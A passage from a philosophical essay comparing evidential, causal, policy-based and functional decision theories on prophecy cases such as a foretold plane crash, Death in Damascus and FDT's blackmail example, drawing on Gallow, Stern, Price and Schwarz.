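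| False-alarm rate *e* | *p*(fly) | *p*(stay) | 1,000 × difference | EDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (everyone gets the warning) | 0.001% | 0.00001% | 0.01 | Fly |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.1 | Fly |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% | 0.1% | 90 | Stay |
| 1 in 1 million | 90.9% | 9.1% | 818 | Stay |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.0% | 50.0% | 490 | Stay |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.99% | 99.0% | 9.8 | Stay |
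| 1 in 100 billion | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 0.1 | Fly |
| 0 (the prophet can't be wrong) | 100% | 100% | 0 | Fly |

EDT recommends staying at home if *e* is between about 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100, and flying otherwise. The difference between the two chances is 1 in 1,000 at both limits and smaller outside them. This difference is roughly (*f* − *g*)/*e* when *e* is large, and roughly *e*/*g* − *e*/*f* when *e* is tiny.

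It makes sense to ignore a prophet who warns nearly everyone. More surprisingly, you should also fly after a warning from a nearly perfect prophet. Staying at home helps, in EDT's sense, only if people who stay are more likely to survive than people who fly. When *e* is 1 in 100 billion, only about 1 in 10,000 people who are warned and stay at home will survive. That chance of survival is worth 0.1, less than the value of the trip.

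This lower limit assumes that the trip is worth 1 even to a passenger who dies on it, which made almost no difference before the prophecy. The assumption is reasonable if the crash comes on the way home from a good holiday. But if the trip is worth nothing to someone who dies, only survivors gain anything from either option, and for small values of *e* you are up to a hundred times as likely to survive if you stay at home. EDT then recommends staying for every *e* below about 1 in 100, however small, and is indifferent if the prophet can't be wrong.

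The wording of the prophecy also matters. If the prophet says that you will die *as a passenger* in a plane crash, being hit by a falling aircraft can't make the prophecy true. People who hear this and stay at home survive at the usual rate, so EDT again recommends staying at home for any *e* between 0 and about 1 in 100.

None of these calculations uses your credence that you will fly, so EDT's advice, unlike CDT's, doesn't change as you deliberate.

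### CDT and an infallible prophet

Suppose the prophet can't be wrong and has said only that you will die in a plane crash. Let C(fly) and C(stay) be your credences, after hearing this, that you will fly and that you will stay. We can neglect the ordinary risks *f* and *g* because they are so small.

| | If you are in fact going to fly | If you are in fact going to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Flying would be worth | 1 | 1,001 |
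| Staying would be worth | 1,000 | 0 |

In both of these cases, which come from Gallow's test with the better-informed observer, the option you are going to take will kill you and the other would save you. The 1,001 is consistent with the prophecy of a crash because, if you are going to stay, the foretold crash is the one at your house, and you learn nothing from the prophecy about the flight you don't take.

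Gallow makes this point with two coins. A black coin lands heads two times in three, and a white coin lands tails two times in three. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white coin, you neither win nor lose money. An oracle tells you that the coin you flip will land tails. If you flip the white coin, the prophecy is about that coin, so flipping the black one would still have been a good bet, worth $30 on average.

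The expected values of your two options under CDT are

flying: 1 + 1,000 × C(stay)

staying: 1,000 × C(fly)

Since the two credences add up to 1, staying is better only if C(fly) is above 0.5005.

Suppose you begin with even odds that you will fly, and the prophecy makes you 99 per cent sure that you will. Staying is then worth 990 and flying is worth 11, so CDT recommends staying. Accepting this advice gives you evidence that you will stay. If your credence that you will fly falls to 10 per cent, staying is worth 100 and flying is worth 901, so CDT now recommends flying.

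CDT's advice reverses only when C(fly) falls below 0.5005. Because an infallible prophecy multiplies the odds that you will fly by 100, this happens only if fewer than about 1 in 100 people in your state of mind would still board. You could be fairly determined to stay at home and CDT's advice would not change.

### Death in Damascus

In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed a case with this structure, known as Death in Damascus. In Gallow's version, you must go to either Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which city you will choose and is waiting for you there. His predictions are extremely reliable, and he won't change his plans if you change yours.

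Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and suppose that Death's predictions are perfect. Under CDT, the value of going to Aleppo equals your credence that you will go to Damascus, because that is also your credence that Death is in Damascus. Likewise, the value of going to Damascus equals your credence that you will go to Aleppo. If you are 70 per cent sure you will choose Damascus, Aleppo is worth 0.7 and Damascus 0.3, so you should choose Aleppo. But if you then come to think you will probably choose Aleppo, Damascus is worth more and you should choose that instead. Under EDT, the two cities are equally good, since you should expect to die in whichever one you choose.

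In this story, Death predicts the future without having seen it, as Omega does in Newcomb's problem. The plane case adds a time traveller, a trip worth 1 and unequal accident rates, but the reason for the instability is the same.

Gallow considers this instability a fault in CDT, because you shouldn't lose permission to do something just by deciding to do it. But he thinks CDT is right about the value of each option. If you are walking towards Damascus, you should believe that you will die there and that you would survive if you went to Aleppo instead.

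Philosophers have proposed several remedies. James Joyce, among others, thinks you should keep adjusting your credences until neither option looks better. In the plane case, this happens when C(fly) is 0.5005 and both options are worth 500.5. You may then choose either. One objection is that walking to the departure gate gives you new evidence that you are flying, so flying looks like a mistake again. A supporter can reply that you had finished deliberating by then.

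Richard Jeffrey suggested choosing only an option that would still look best if you assumed you had finally decided on it. Neither option passes this test in the plane case, so you can't use the test to choose between them.

You could also toss a coin to decide whether to fly. If Death can predict your decisions but not your coin, this gives you an even chance of surviving. It doesn't help if the prophecy comes from a time traveller who has read the accident report, because the report was written after the coin landed. On the invented accident rates, given that the prophecy is true, a fair coin would have a 99 per cent chance of landing on the side you assigned to flying.

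Another approach is to assume you will take each option in turn and compare it with the alternative. If you will fly, staying would be better by 999. If you will stay, flying would be better by 1,001. This approach therefore slightly favors flying, however confident you are about your choice. But the comparison depends on the value of the trip, which seems a strangely small consideration when your life is at stake.

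In *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, Gallow discusses MaxRat, a stable alternative to CDT. Jack Spencer rejects MaxRat because it conflicts with a principle that sounds obviously true: if you know you will choose an option, and you know it is better than all the others, you are permitted to choose it. Gallow agrees that MaxRat conflicts with the principle, but argues that orthodox CDT and Spencer's own theory do too. If he is right, the principle gives no reason to prefer those theories to MaxRat.

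### CDT when the prophet can be wrong

The instability is much milder if the prophet sometimes gives false alarms. Suppose the prophet is a traveller whose true warnings come from knowing how you die, and whose false alarms are unrelated to the state of your plane. If you are going to fly, there is a chance *p*(fly) that the flight will kill you and that staying would save you. If you are going to stay, there is a chance *p*(stay) that an aircraft will hit your house and that flying would save you. Neglecting the ordinary risks again, CDT recommends staying if

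C(fly) × *p*(fly) − C(stay) × *p*(stay) > 1/1,000

| False-alarm rate *e* | CDT recommends staying if C(fly) is above about |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 34% |
| 0 | 50% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, CDT still recommends staying when you are 97 per cent sure that you will stay. If you become surer, you should conclude that the warning was almost certainly false and that the flight is probably no more dangerous than usual, so the trip looks worth taking. But someone who follows Joyce's method would stop deliberating when about 98 per cent sure of staying, which is close to a clear recommendation to stay.

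The instability arises because the traveller's knowledge depends on what you end up doing. A warning from a mechanic who has inspected the engine doesn't cause this problem. The engine's condition doesn't depend on whether you board, so your credence about your own choice doesn't affect the calculation. CDT and EDT both recommend not boarding if the warning raises the chance of a fatal failure by more than about 1 in 1,000.

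### Whether foreknowledge raises a new problem

David Lewis, who defended CDT, said in 1981 that he had no firm views on cases involving foreknowledge, which he called "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". The following year he wrote to Wlodek Rabinowicz that it seemed "completely unclear what conduct would be rational" for someone with foreknowledge.

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, quotes both remarks and argues that Lewis's difficulty was deeper than Lewis realised. Suppose a free bet on a fair coin pays $100 if you correctly call heads and $50 if you correctly call tails. Going by the coin's chances, calling heads is worth $50 on average and calling tails $25. But a supernatural informant tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails about 99 per cent of the time. Going by that evidence,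 calling heads is worth about $1 on average and calling tails about $49.50.

Lewis held that evidence of this sort should override the chances when you form your credences, so he should call tails. Price then adds the option of not betting. The informant's news is now only about what happens if you bet, and under Lewis's theory you should ignore what your choice merely indicates, so you would go back to 50 per cent and call heads. It is hard to see why being allowed to refuse a free bet should change how you bet.

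Price's solution is to redefine causal dependence so that an event depends causally on your act if an expert, reasoning from your position as the person deciding, would treat the act as evidence about the event. CDT and EDT then always agree, and both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Price says this doesn't imply that people can rid themselves of a harmful gene by giving up smoking, because a clear-headed person deciding whether to smoke already knows how strongly they want to, so their choice gives them no further evidence about their genes.

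Price's proposal gives the same results as EDT in the flight case. If the prophet is infallible, you are certain to die whether you fly or stay, so on his view your death wouldn't depend causally on your boarding the plane. That is hard to believe if you board the plane and die when it crashes. Price replies that anyone who finds this too strange can keep the ordinary notion of a cause, provided they accept that rational people sometimes disregard causes and follow the evidence. This is a more plausible account of causes, but a causal decision theorist will reject the claim about rationality.

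In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2015), Christopher Hitchcock applies diagrams of cause and effect to choices involving crystal balls and time travellers. Under ordinary CDT, you first update your credences on everything you know, including the prophecy, and then ask what each act would cause. As Gallow explains, Hitchcock reverses this order, so you first suppose that you perform the act and then update on the prophecy.

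Gallow illustrates the difference with two Christmas presents, one for you and one for your sister, where one contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on either present, and an oracle tells you that the one with the sticker will contain the toy. On Hitchcock's rule, you suppose that you put the sticker on your own present, add the oracle's news, and conclude that you have the toy, so you should put the sticker there. Under ordinary CDT, it doesn't matter where you put it, because a sticker can't change what is in the box.

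Gallow sides with CDT. If your sister paid $90 to put the sticker on her present, and you could see inside both, you would think she was wasting her money whichever present held the toy. Anyone who finds this convincing has a reason to reject Hitchcock's rule for the plane too, because the rule gives the same advice there as EDT, including flying if the prophet is infallible. If you suppose that you fly and then update on the warning, your chance of dying is *p*(fly), and if you suppose that you stay, it is *p*(stay).

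Spencer (2018), in *No Crystal Balls*, argues that these problems can't arise because crystal balls are impossible. He uses "crystal ball" to mean anything in the present, including a time traveller's memories, that carries information about parts of the future that are not yet determined. If he is right, these problems can't be counterexamples to CDT.

Even if Spencer is right, someone could believe they had met a prophet and need to decide what to do. Gallow says that it could be rational to take foreknowledge seriously even if it is impossible. Reuben Stern points out that some people trust psychics, and that mistaken people need advice too. Spencer's argument also does not rule out a prophet who foretells a crash that present causes already make certain.

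Gallow thinks foreknowledge raises no new problem for CDT. Some versions of CDT go wrong because they rely on an event's chance at the time of choosing. If a flight has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing when you decide, they recommend flying after any prophecy, however reliable. Gallow thinks this is the wrong way to work out what an act would bring about. If you are going to fly and die, flying would kill you, whatever the chances were beforehand. And when you imagine choosing differently, you should hold fixed anything your choice doesn't affect, such as how somebody else's coin lands.

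The table for the infallible prophet follows these two principles. They don't remove the instability, but Death in Damascus has the same instability without any foreknowledge. Gallow is right that a causal decision theorist needs an answer to that case anyway. But the answer may not be acceptable for the plane, because a rule that lets you choose either city seems less satisfactory when one option is usually much more likely to kill you than the other.

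### The pauper's armour

A prophecy that you will survive makes CDT unstable in the opposite direction. In the pauper's problem, which Lewis and others have discussed, a prince is sending you into battle. Your chance of surviving is 10 per cent without armour and 90 per cent with it, but the armour would cost your life savings. An oracle tells you that you will survive. In Gallow's version, your life is worth 10 and your savings 1.

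| | If you are in fact going to buy armour | If you are in fact going to go without |
|---|---|---|
| Buying would be worth | 10 | 9 |
| Going without would be worth | 2 | 11 |

If you are going to buy the armour, it will probably be what saves you. Going without it would leave you with your savings and a 10 per cent chance of living, worth 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. If you are not going to buy it, you will survive anyway and keep your savings. Buying it would then cost you your savings and expose you to a 10 per cent risk of death, so it would be worth 9.

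Let *c* be your credence that you will buy the armour. Buying is worth 10*c* + 9(1 − *c*) = 9 + *c*, and going without is worth 2*c* + 11(1 − *c*) = 11 − 9*c*. The two are equal when *c* is 1/5. CDT recommends buying above that and going without below it. Unlike in the plane case, the advice looks better as you become more confident that you will follow it.

EDT always recommends not buying armour, because you are certain to survive and the armour would only cost you money. But if you buy it and live, it probably saved your life.

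The oracle's news also affects *c*. People who buy armour are nine times as likely to survive as people who don't, so the news multiplies by nine the odds that you will buy it. CDT would recommend going without only if, before taking the news into account, you thought yourself less than about 3 per cent likely to buy it. So CDT would recommend the precaution to most people who hear this prophecy.

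Adam Bales has shown that you can get any verdict here by choosing a suitable account of what each act would bring about. Gallow replies that the versions of CDT that always recommend buying, or always recommend not buying, give bad advice in one of his coin cases.

### The foretold medical test

Stern describes a case closer to the plane prophecy in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*. You would enjoy smoking but would hate to get lung cancer. An oracle tells you that smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening your lungs, and that a future medical test will show that your lungs have blackened. Should you smoke?

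Stern thinks you should smoke, because you already know that your lungs will blacken "no matter what you do" and may as well enjoy the cigarettes. Taken literally, this is the same mistake as in the futility argument, but Stern also has a decision rule that doesn't depend on this reasoning.

He developed the rule because he thinks Hitchcock's rule gives the wrong results in other cases. Suppose the oracle adds that a certain gene also blackens people's lungs while making them less likely to get cancer. If you don't smoke and your lungs are going to blacken anyway, you probably have this gene. On Hitchcock's rule, that is a reason not to smoke. Stern objects that a causal decision theorist shouldn't accept this reason, because not smoking can't give you the gene.

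His other example, which he credits to Nevin Climenhaga, makes the mistake easier to see. A burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random tonight and break down its door if necessary. Your infallible crystal ball shows that your own front door will be down tomorrow. If you kick it down yourself, that explains what you saw in the crystal ball, and the chance that the burglar picked your house falls back to 1 in 1,000. On Hitchcock's rule, you should kick the door down even if it hurts your foot. But the burglar chooses a house in the same way whatever you do to your door. Stern says that CDT should therefore recommend leaving the door alone, though he doesn't say whether CDT is right about this.

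Stern's rule is to treat the foretold event as if its cause were unconnected with your choice and with the event's other usual causes. If the prophecy is that your lungs will blacken, you imagine an outside force blackening them. Smoking then does no further harm, whether or not you have the gene. Similarly, if the prophecy is that your door will be broken down, you imagine something unconnected with you or the burglar breaking it down, so kicking it gives you no evidence about the burglar.

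You have no evidence for this assumption, and Stern admits that you shouldn't believe it, since your lungs may well blacken because you smoke. He defends reasoning as if it were true by arguing that a genuine choice must be independent of everything you already have evidence about, so while deliberating you can ignore the possibilities in which it isn't. He finds a similar idea in the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that our present choices are, for us, irrelevant to any past event. Stern extends this to the parts of the future that you have learned about.

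Gallow disagrees about smoking. He stipulates that you are very confident that only smoking blackens people's lungs, so the prophecy is also evidence that you will probably smoke. If you do smoke and die of lung cancer, your choice will have caused your death, and somebody watching would have wanted you to refuse the cigarettes. Stern's rule lets you ignore these possibilities.

If you don't smoke, you have evidence that the prophecy was false or misleading, or that you have misremembered it. Gallow concludes that you shouldn't take the prophecy for granted while you are deciding. In his oversleeping example, you know you will miss the meeting only because you are going to stay in bed, so this knowledge can't be a good reason for staying there.

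He also gives a simpler case, in which you can have either $1 or $100 and an oracle tells you that you will take the $1. You should still take the $100. If you do, the oracle was wrong or you misheard, and you are $99 better off than if you had taken the $1.

A variation on this case is a problem for Stern's rule. Suppose the oracle says that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. If you hold that fixed, you will be $100 richer whether you take the $1 or the $100, so the rule permits you to take the $1. But you would expect to be $100 richer only because you expected to take the $100. Gallow thinks the rule's advice here is plainly bad, and this case is the most convincing objection to the rule in the dispute.

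Gallow's extra assumption about smoking matters, however, because if something else could also blacken your lungs, refusing the cigarettes may be evidence of that cause rather than against the oracle. Gallow accepts that CDT becomes unstable in Stern's version with the gene. If you don't smoke, you probably have the gene and smoking would have done no harm. If you do smoke, you probably don't have it, and smoking is probably killing you.

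Stern returns to foreknowledge in *The Chances of Choices*, where he considers a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if their mothers smoked, because the other causes of low birthweight are more dangerous. Smoking would therefore be good news about the baby's genes but couldn't change them, and Stern says CDT favours not smoking. He refers readers to Gallow's paper on the role of foreknowledge, and grants that some may find such cases too unrealistic to matter much.

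He also explores the idea that, just before you make a genuine choice, you must have an equal chance of choosing each option. This would somewhat support the even starting odds in the plane examples, but the odds would still change to 100 to 1 once you took an infallible prophecy into account.

### Applying the medical test to the flight

If the prophet can't be wrong, you should fly under Stern's rule, because you hold the crash death fixed and the trip is worth 1. Gallow's reason for not smoking doesn't apply to this prophet, because staying at home would show that an aircraft was going to hit your house, not that the prophecy was false. Like the gene, the falling aircraft is another way for the foretold event to happen, so CDT is unstable here too.

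If the prophet can be wrong, deciding to stay at home is evidence that either the prophecy is a false alarm or a falling aircraft will kill you. A false alarm is far more likely if the false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000, but a falling aircraft is far more likely if the rate is 1 in 10 billion. Gallow's advice about smoking therefore applies well to an ordinary, fallible prophet, but not to one whose false alarms are much rarer than deaths from falling aircraft.

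Stern's advice after a fallible warning is less clear, because he says his rule can be applied to uncertain evidence in more than one way and doesn't settle on one. Gallow describes the rule as choosing as if your choice gave you no information about anything on which you have evidence. On that reading, you would treat the risk of dying in a crash as the same for both options, so you would always fly. When *e* is 1 in 10,000, you would ignore the difference between a 9 per cent risk and a 0.1 per cent risk. Stern could avoid this result by choosing a version of the rule in which the risk still depends on what you do.

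The prophecy that you will die as a passenger most closely matches Gallow's version of the medical test, in which your lungs are very unlikely to blacken unless you smoke. Similarly, you can't die as a passenger without boarding. Gallow's reasoning supports staying at home, since that would make the prophecy false. Stern's rule is hard to apply here, because you would have to imagine staying at home while holding fixed that you die on board.

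Even this match isn't perfect, because smoking is dangerous whether or not an oracle mentions it. You still have a good reason to refuse cigarettes after deciding that the oracle was wrong. But a flight is normally safe, and the prophecy was your only reason to avoid it. Once you are sure that you will stay at home, you should conclude that the warning was a false alarm and that you are probably missing the trip for nothing. With a highly reliable prophet, CDT recommends flying on these grounds only if you are almost certain that you will stay at home, with a credence below about 1 in 1,000 that you will fly.

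In the comment thread, wedrifid wanted to avoid planes even when the foretold death was certain. EDT doesn't support this, and CDT supports it only while you think you are likely to fly. Wedrifid's reason was that people who avoid planes are less likely to hear the prophecy. That isn't a reason to avoid planes under either theory, because you have already heard the prophecy by the time you choose.

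## Working out what a policy chosen in advance advises

wedrifid's reason for staying off planes starts from how things stood before the prophet spoke. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. The prophet can't be wrong, so once you have heard the prophecy you should be certain of dying in a plane crash, whatever precautions you take.
2. An ordinary calculation with that certainty favours flying, because you die either way and flying at least gives you the trip.
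3. But you already had a way of responding to such prophecies before you heard this one.
4. If you respond by avoiding planes, the prophecy would rarely be true of you, so a prophet who is never wrong will rarely give it to you.
5. People who respond by avoiding planes therefore die in crashes less often than people who respond by flying.
6. So you should avoid planes, even now that you have heard the prophecy and know that this won't save you.

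MugaSofer agreed that a person who avoids crashes is less likely to hear the prophecy, but didn't see why this should matter to someone who had already heard it. The dispute is therefore about the last step, not the calculations before it.

### The calculation for an infallible prophet

Suppose a prophet warns you whenever you are going to die in a plane crash, and never otherwise. You fly if you hear nothing, so your policy only has to specify what you do if you are warned. We weight the possible histories by the whole-history rule, removing the inconsistent ones and scaling up the weights of the rest.

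Suppose your policy is to fly even if warned. Either the prophet says nothing and the flight is safe (weight 1 − *f*), or the prophet warns you and the plane crashes (weight *f*). Both histories are consistent and their weights add up to 1, so your chance of dying is *f*, or 1 in 100,000.

If your policy is to avoid flying when warned, there are four candidates.

| History | Weight | Consistent? |
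|---|---|---|
| No warning, you fly and land safely | 1 − *f* | Yes |
| No warning, you fly and die | *f* | No, the prophet would have warned you |
| Warning, you stay at home and an aircraft kills you | *g* | Yes |
| Warning, you stay at home and live | 1 − *g* | No, the prophet is never wrong |

The two consistent histories have a total weight of 1 − *f* + *g*, so your chance of dying is

*g* / (1 − *f* + *g*) = about 1 in 10 million

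Avoidance lowers your chance of death by *f* − *g*, which is worth 0.0099, as in the choice without a prophecy. You lose the trip only if you hear a warning, which happens about once in 10 million trips, so the average loss is one ten-millionth. The gain is about 99,000 times the loss. Never flying would be just as safe, but you would lose every trip.

Avoiders' flights crash less often, even though avoiders do nothing to the engines, because no consistent history contains a day when an avoider's flight would crash and their house is safe. This relies on the whole-history rule. If the message came through one of Deutsch's time loops, you would learn nothing from it about the flight, and avoidance would only make you miss trips.

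An avoider's risk would be even lower if the prophet always chose the reassuring announcement when either would be true. Either would be true of an avoider when only the house is doomed, so this prophet would warn an avoider only when the flight and the house were both doomed, which is 1 day in a trillion.

If the prophet gives false alarms at a rate *e*, an avoider also loses a trip with each false alarm. Avoidance is then the better policy if *e* is below about 1 in 100. EDT has the same upper limit on *e*, but it also has a lower limit, which policy choice does not. Policy choice therefore still recommends staying at home after a warning from a nearly perfect prophet.

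A commenter in the thread pointed out that the argument also applies to people who would exploit a prophecy. Suppose that if you heard the date of your death, you would perform a stunt every year until then, and that each stunt has a 50 per cent chance of killing you. An infallible prophet could give you a date ten years away only if you were going to survive ten stunts, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,000. You would be far more likely to hear that you had a year or two left.

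### When the prophecy doesn't depend on your policy

Now suppose that a pilot with a stolen aircraft has decided to kill you, for reasons unrelated to your travel habits. He will ram your flight if you fly and your house if you don't, and the prophet, who knows this, tells you that you will die in a plane crash. You would hear the prophecy and die in the crash whatever your policy was, so avoiding planes would only make you miss the trip.

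*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes a useful test for telling such cases apart, which is to ask whether an irrevocable resolution made beforehand would have helped. In Newcomb's problem it would, because resolving to take one box would cause the predictor to fill it. Yudkowsky's contrasting example is an imaginary gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum is evidence that you have the gene, but it also protects you a little. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew die of abscesses, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. Resolving not to chew would leave your genes unchanged and deprive you of the protection. Similarly, resolving to avoid planes would not make the pilot change his mind.

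You may not know which sort of prophecy you would be facing. In that case you can weigh the two cases by how likely each one is. Let *c* be your credence, before you hear anything, that the prophecy would depend on your policy. Let *q* be the chance of hearing it if it wouldn't. Avoidance gains you about 0.0099 in the first case and costs you *q* in the second, so it is the better policy if

*c* × 0.0099 > (1 − *c*) × *q*

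| Chance *q* of a prophecy that ignores your policy | Avoid if *c* is above about |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |

If murderous pilots are as rare as ordinary crashes, even a slight suspicion that the prophecy depends on your policy is enough to favour avoiding planes.

For policy choice, *c* must be your credence before the message. Suppose you are an avoider, *q* is 1 in 100,000 and you began with even odds between the two cases. A prophet whose message depended on your policy would hardly ever have warned you, so after a warning you should be about 99 per cent sure that you are in the case where avoidance is useless. Under policy choice, you should still stay at home, because the calculation already accounts for how rarely avoiders are warned. That rarity is the source of the gain.

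### Updateless and functional decision theory

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, generalizes this. The agent uses the credences it had before any observation to compare policies, each of which pairs every possible observation with an act. When the agent then observes something, it performs the act that the best policy pairs with that observation.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reach much the same rule from a different starting point in *Functional Decision Theory*. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function whose inputs are the agent's beliefs and observations. An accurate predictor has to compute the same function. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, the other will too, although neither affects the other. An agent who imagines choosing differently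 should therefore also imagine that the predictor had predicted differently. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, and it includes causal dependence as a special case.

In slightly simplified notation, after an observation *x* the two theories choose the act *a* that makes these quantities largest:

CDT: E(value | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*)

FDT: E(value | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*))

E stands for expected value, and "do" means that you set one variable and recalculate only what depends on it. A causal decision theorist who has heard the warning treats it as a known fact and changes only the act. In functional decision theory (FDT), the warning determines that the agent is choosing the output for "warned", but the agent doesn't assume that the warning would still have come if that output had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses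 a whole policy at once, though this makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

Two of their examples match the two sorts of prophecy. In the first, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret unless you pay her $1,000. Publication would cost you $1,000,000, but it would incriminate her too, so she starts the program only if she predicts that you would pay. CDT and EDT recommend paying once the blackmail letter has come, so people who follow them are good targets. FDT recommends refusing. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of people who would refuse, refusers lose $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 that payers lose. An FDT agent therefore refuses even after getting the letter, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that the secret will come out. If the error rate were above 0.1 per cent, refusing would cost more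 on average, and the agent should pay.

The other example is their version of Death in Damascus, in which fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. FDT recommends staying in Damascus and saving the money, since Death will find you in either city.

FDT recommends staying off the plane if the prophecy is like the blackmail letter, because whether the blackmailer writes to you depends on how you would respond. It recommends taking the trip if the prophecy is like Death's appointment, because Death comes for you however you would respond. FDT also applies to a time traveller's prophecy, even if the traveller knows nothing about how you make decisions, because the traveller's report depends on the crash that kills you, and your being in that crash depends on whether you board.

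However, the theory doesn't specify which things depend on your decision. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working this out from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They also have no full account of how to imagine the mathematically impossible case in which a function gives a different output from its actual one. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that when mathematicians assume something impossible, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT worked like that, it would be useless for comparing options. He asks why the agent shouldn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", which is at least possible. That supposition is enough for the plane calculation.

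### Acting for a lower expected utility

Suppose all of this is right, and you are at the departure gate, having heard the prophecy. MugaSofer asked why you should now do something with a lower expected utility. Schwarz raises the same question with a blackmail case in which paying $1 would buy the blackmailer's silence and exposure would ruin you. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not perfect, and you are certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing wouldn't help your reputation. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Similarly, at the gate you can no longer avoid having heard the prophecy.

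The invented figures make the objection look even stronger. An avoider hears the warning so rarely that avoidance would remain the better policy even if staying at home after a warning meant a loss of 99,000, or 99 times the value of your life. On these grounds, a person could accept ruin and torture while knowing that an aircraft was about to kill them anyway. The advice is less extreme if you are unsure how the prophecy works. If the two sorts of prophecy are equally likely and *q* is 1 in 100,000, the largest loss worth accepting falls to about 980.

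wedrifid's supporters can point out that avoiders do better on average, with an expected utility of 1,000.9999 compared with 1,000.99 for people who fly regardless. But among the people who actually hear an infallible warning, those who fly get 1 and those who stay at home get 0. Which average should count? Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, argues that it is only fair to compare people who face the same choice, and that for this purpose everything outside their control must be the same. For the plane, that means comparing people on days when the aircraft are in the same condition.

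| The day | Flies even if warned | Avoids if warned |
|---|---|---|
| Flight safe, house safe | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Flight safe, aircraft would hit house | 1,001 | 1,001 if not warned, 0 if warned |
| Flight would crash, aircraft would hit house | 1 | 0 |
| Flight would crash, house safe | 1 | No consistent history |

On every day that both groups can face, people who fly regardless do at least as well as those who avoid flying. The avoiders do better overall only because they never face the day in the bottom row. Schwarz says something similar about Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers get rich because they have better boxes to choose from.

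Schwarz's objection counts against wedrifid's reason for staying home, but not against the causal reason, which is that most people who fly and die would have lived if they had stayed home.

Schwarz doesn't think that comparing results favours his own side either. He discusses a bet from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 per cent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you choose, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. Either way, EDT recommends the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 rather than $1 and a losing bet loses $1 rather than $2. But people who always back the Yankees gain an average of 70 cents a bet, while people who always back the Red Sox lose the same amount. Policy choice and CDT both recommend the Yankees.

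An evidential decision theorist can reply that the long-run average leaves out what the predictor has just told you. Schwarz concludes that these comparisons always beg the question, because each side defines "the same choice" in whatever way makes its own theory win. Bales, in *Richness and rationality*, also holds that who ends up richer doesn't settle whether CDT is right.

Schwarz also objects that FDT counts more than the effects of your own policy. Suppose having children would make you miserable, and your father probably followed FDT when he faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist. You would rather exist, even miserably, so FDT recommends having them. A causal decision theorist in the same position would stay childless and be happier. The plane calculation doesn't have this problem, because in it you suppose something only about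 yourself.

### The defenders' replies

Yudkowsky and Soares think we should judge a decision theory by how well its followers do, at least in problems where the results depend on what agents do and not on which theory they use. They argue that you would want your daughter to follow the theory whose followers get more of what they want, and that it would be odd to call another theory correct but hide its textbooks from her in case she did worse by it. They also expect a correct theory to recommend its own use. CDT fails this test, because a causal decision theorist who expects to meet predictors would choose, if possible, to stop following CDT before the predictions are made.

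Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wants to build a successful agent might have reason to build one that refuses blackmail, but he denies that this makes each refusal rational. The engineer could also get the same behaviour by giving the agent different desires. A proud person who would rather be ruined than give in can refuse blackmail while following CDT. Similarly, many people who believed the prophecy would find the flight unbearable, so the trip would no longer be worth 1 to them and might have negative value. They would stay at home on an ordinary calculation, and would get the benefits of the policy without having heard of it.

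Another defence is that the person who regrets the policy may never exist. LessWrong user dxu, quoted by a commenter on Schwarz's post, argues that when you imagine yourself being blackmailed, you may be imagining a hypothetical version of yourself, and that your decision helps determine whether that version is real. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Another commenter points out that if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, a person who would refuse never receives a letter, so FDT's supposed losses can't occur. Schwarz replies that he had fallible predictors in mind.

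This defence works only partly for the plane. If the prophecy is that you will die *as a passenger*, and the prophet is never wrong, then no consistent avoider ever hears it, so nobody loses anything by following the policy. But the original prophecy is only that you will die in a plane crash, and falling aircraft also kill people on the ground. About one avoider in 10 million will hear the prophecy, stay at home and be killed there by a falling aircraft. Those people miss the trip because they followed the policy, even though the prophet was right.

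Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from premises the other would accept. The defenders are right that avoidance is the better policy to have had, provided the prophecy depends on the policy. But to conclude that you should stay home after a warning, you also need the premise that a rational act is one that the best policy prescribes, which Schwarz rejects.

### Binding yourself in advance

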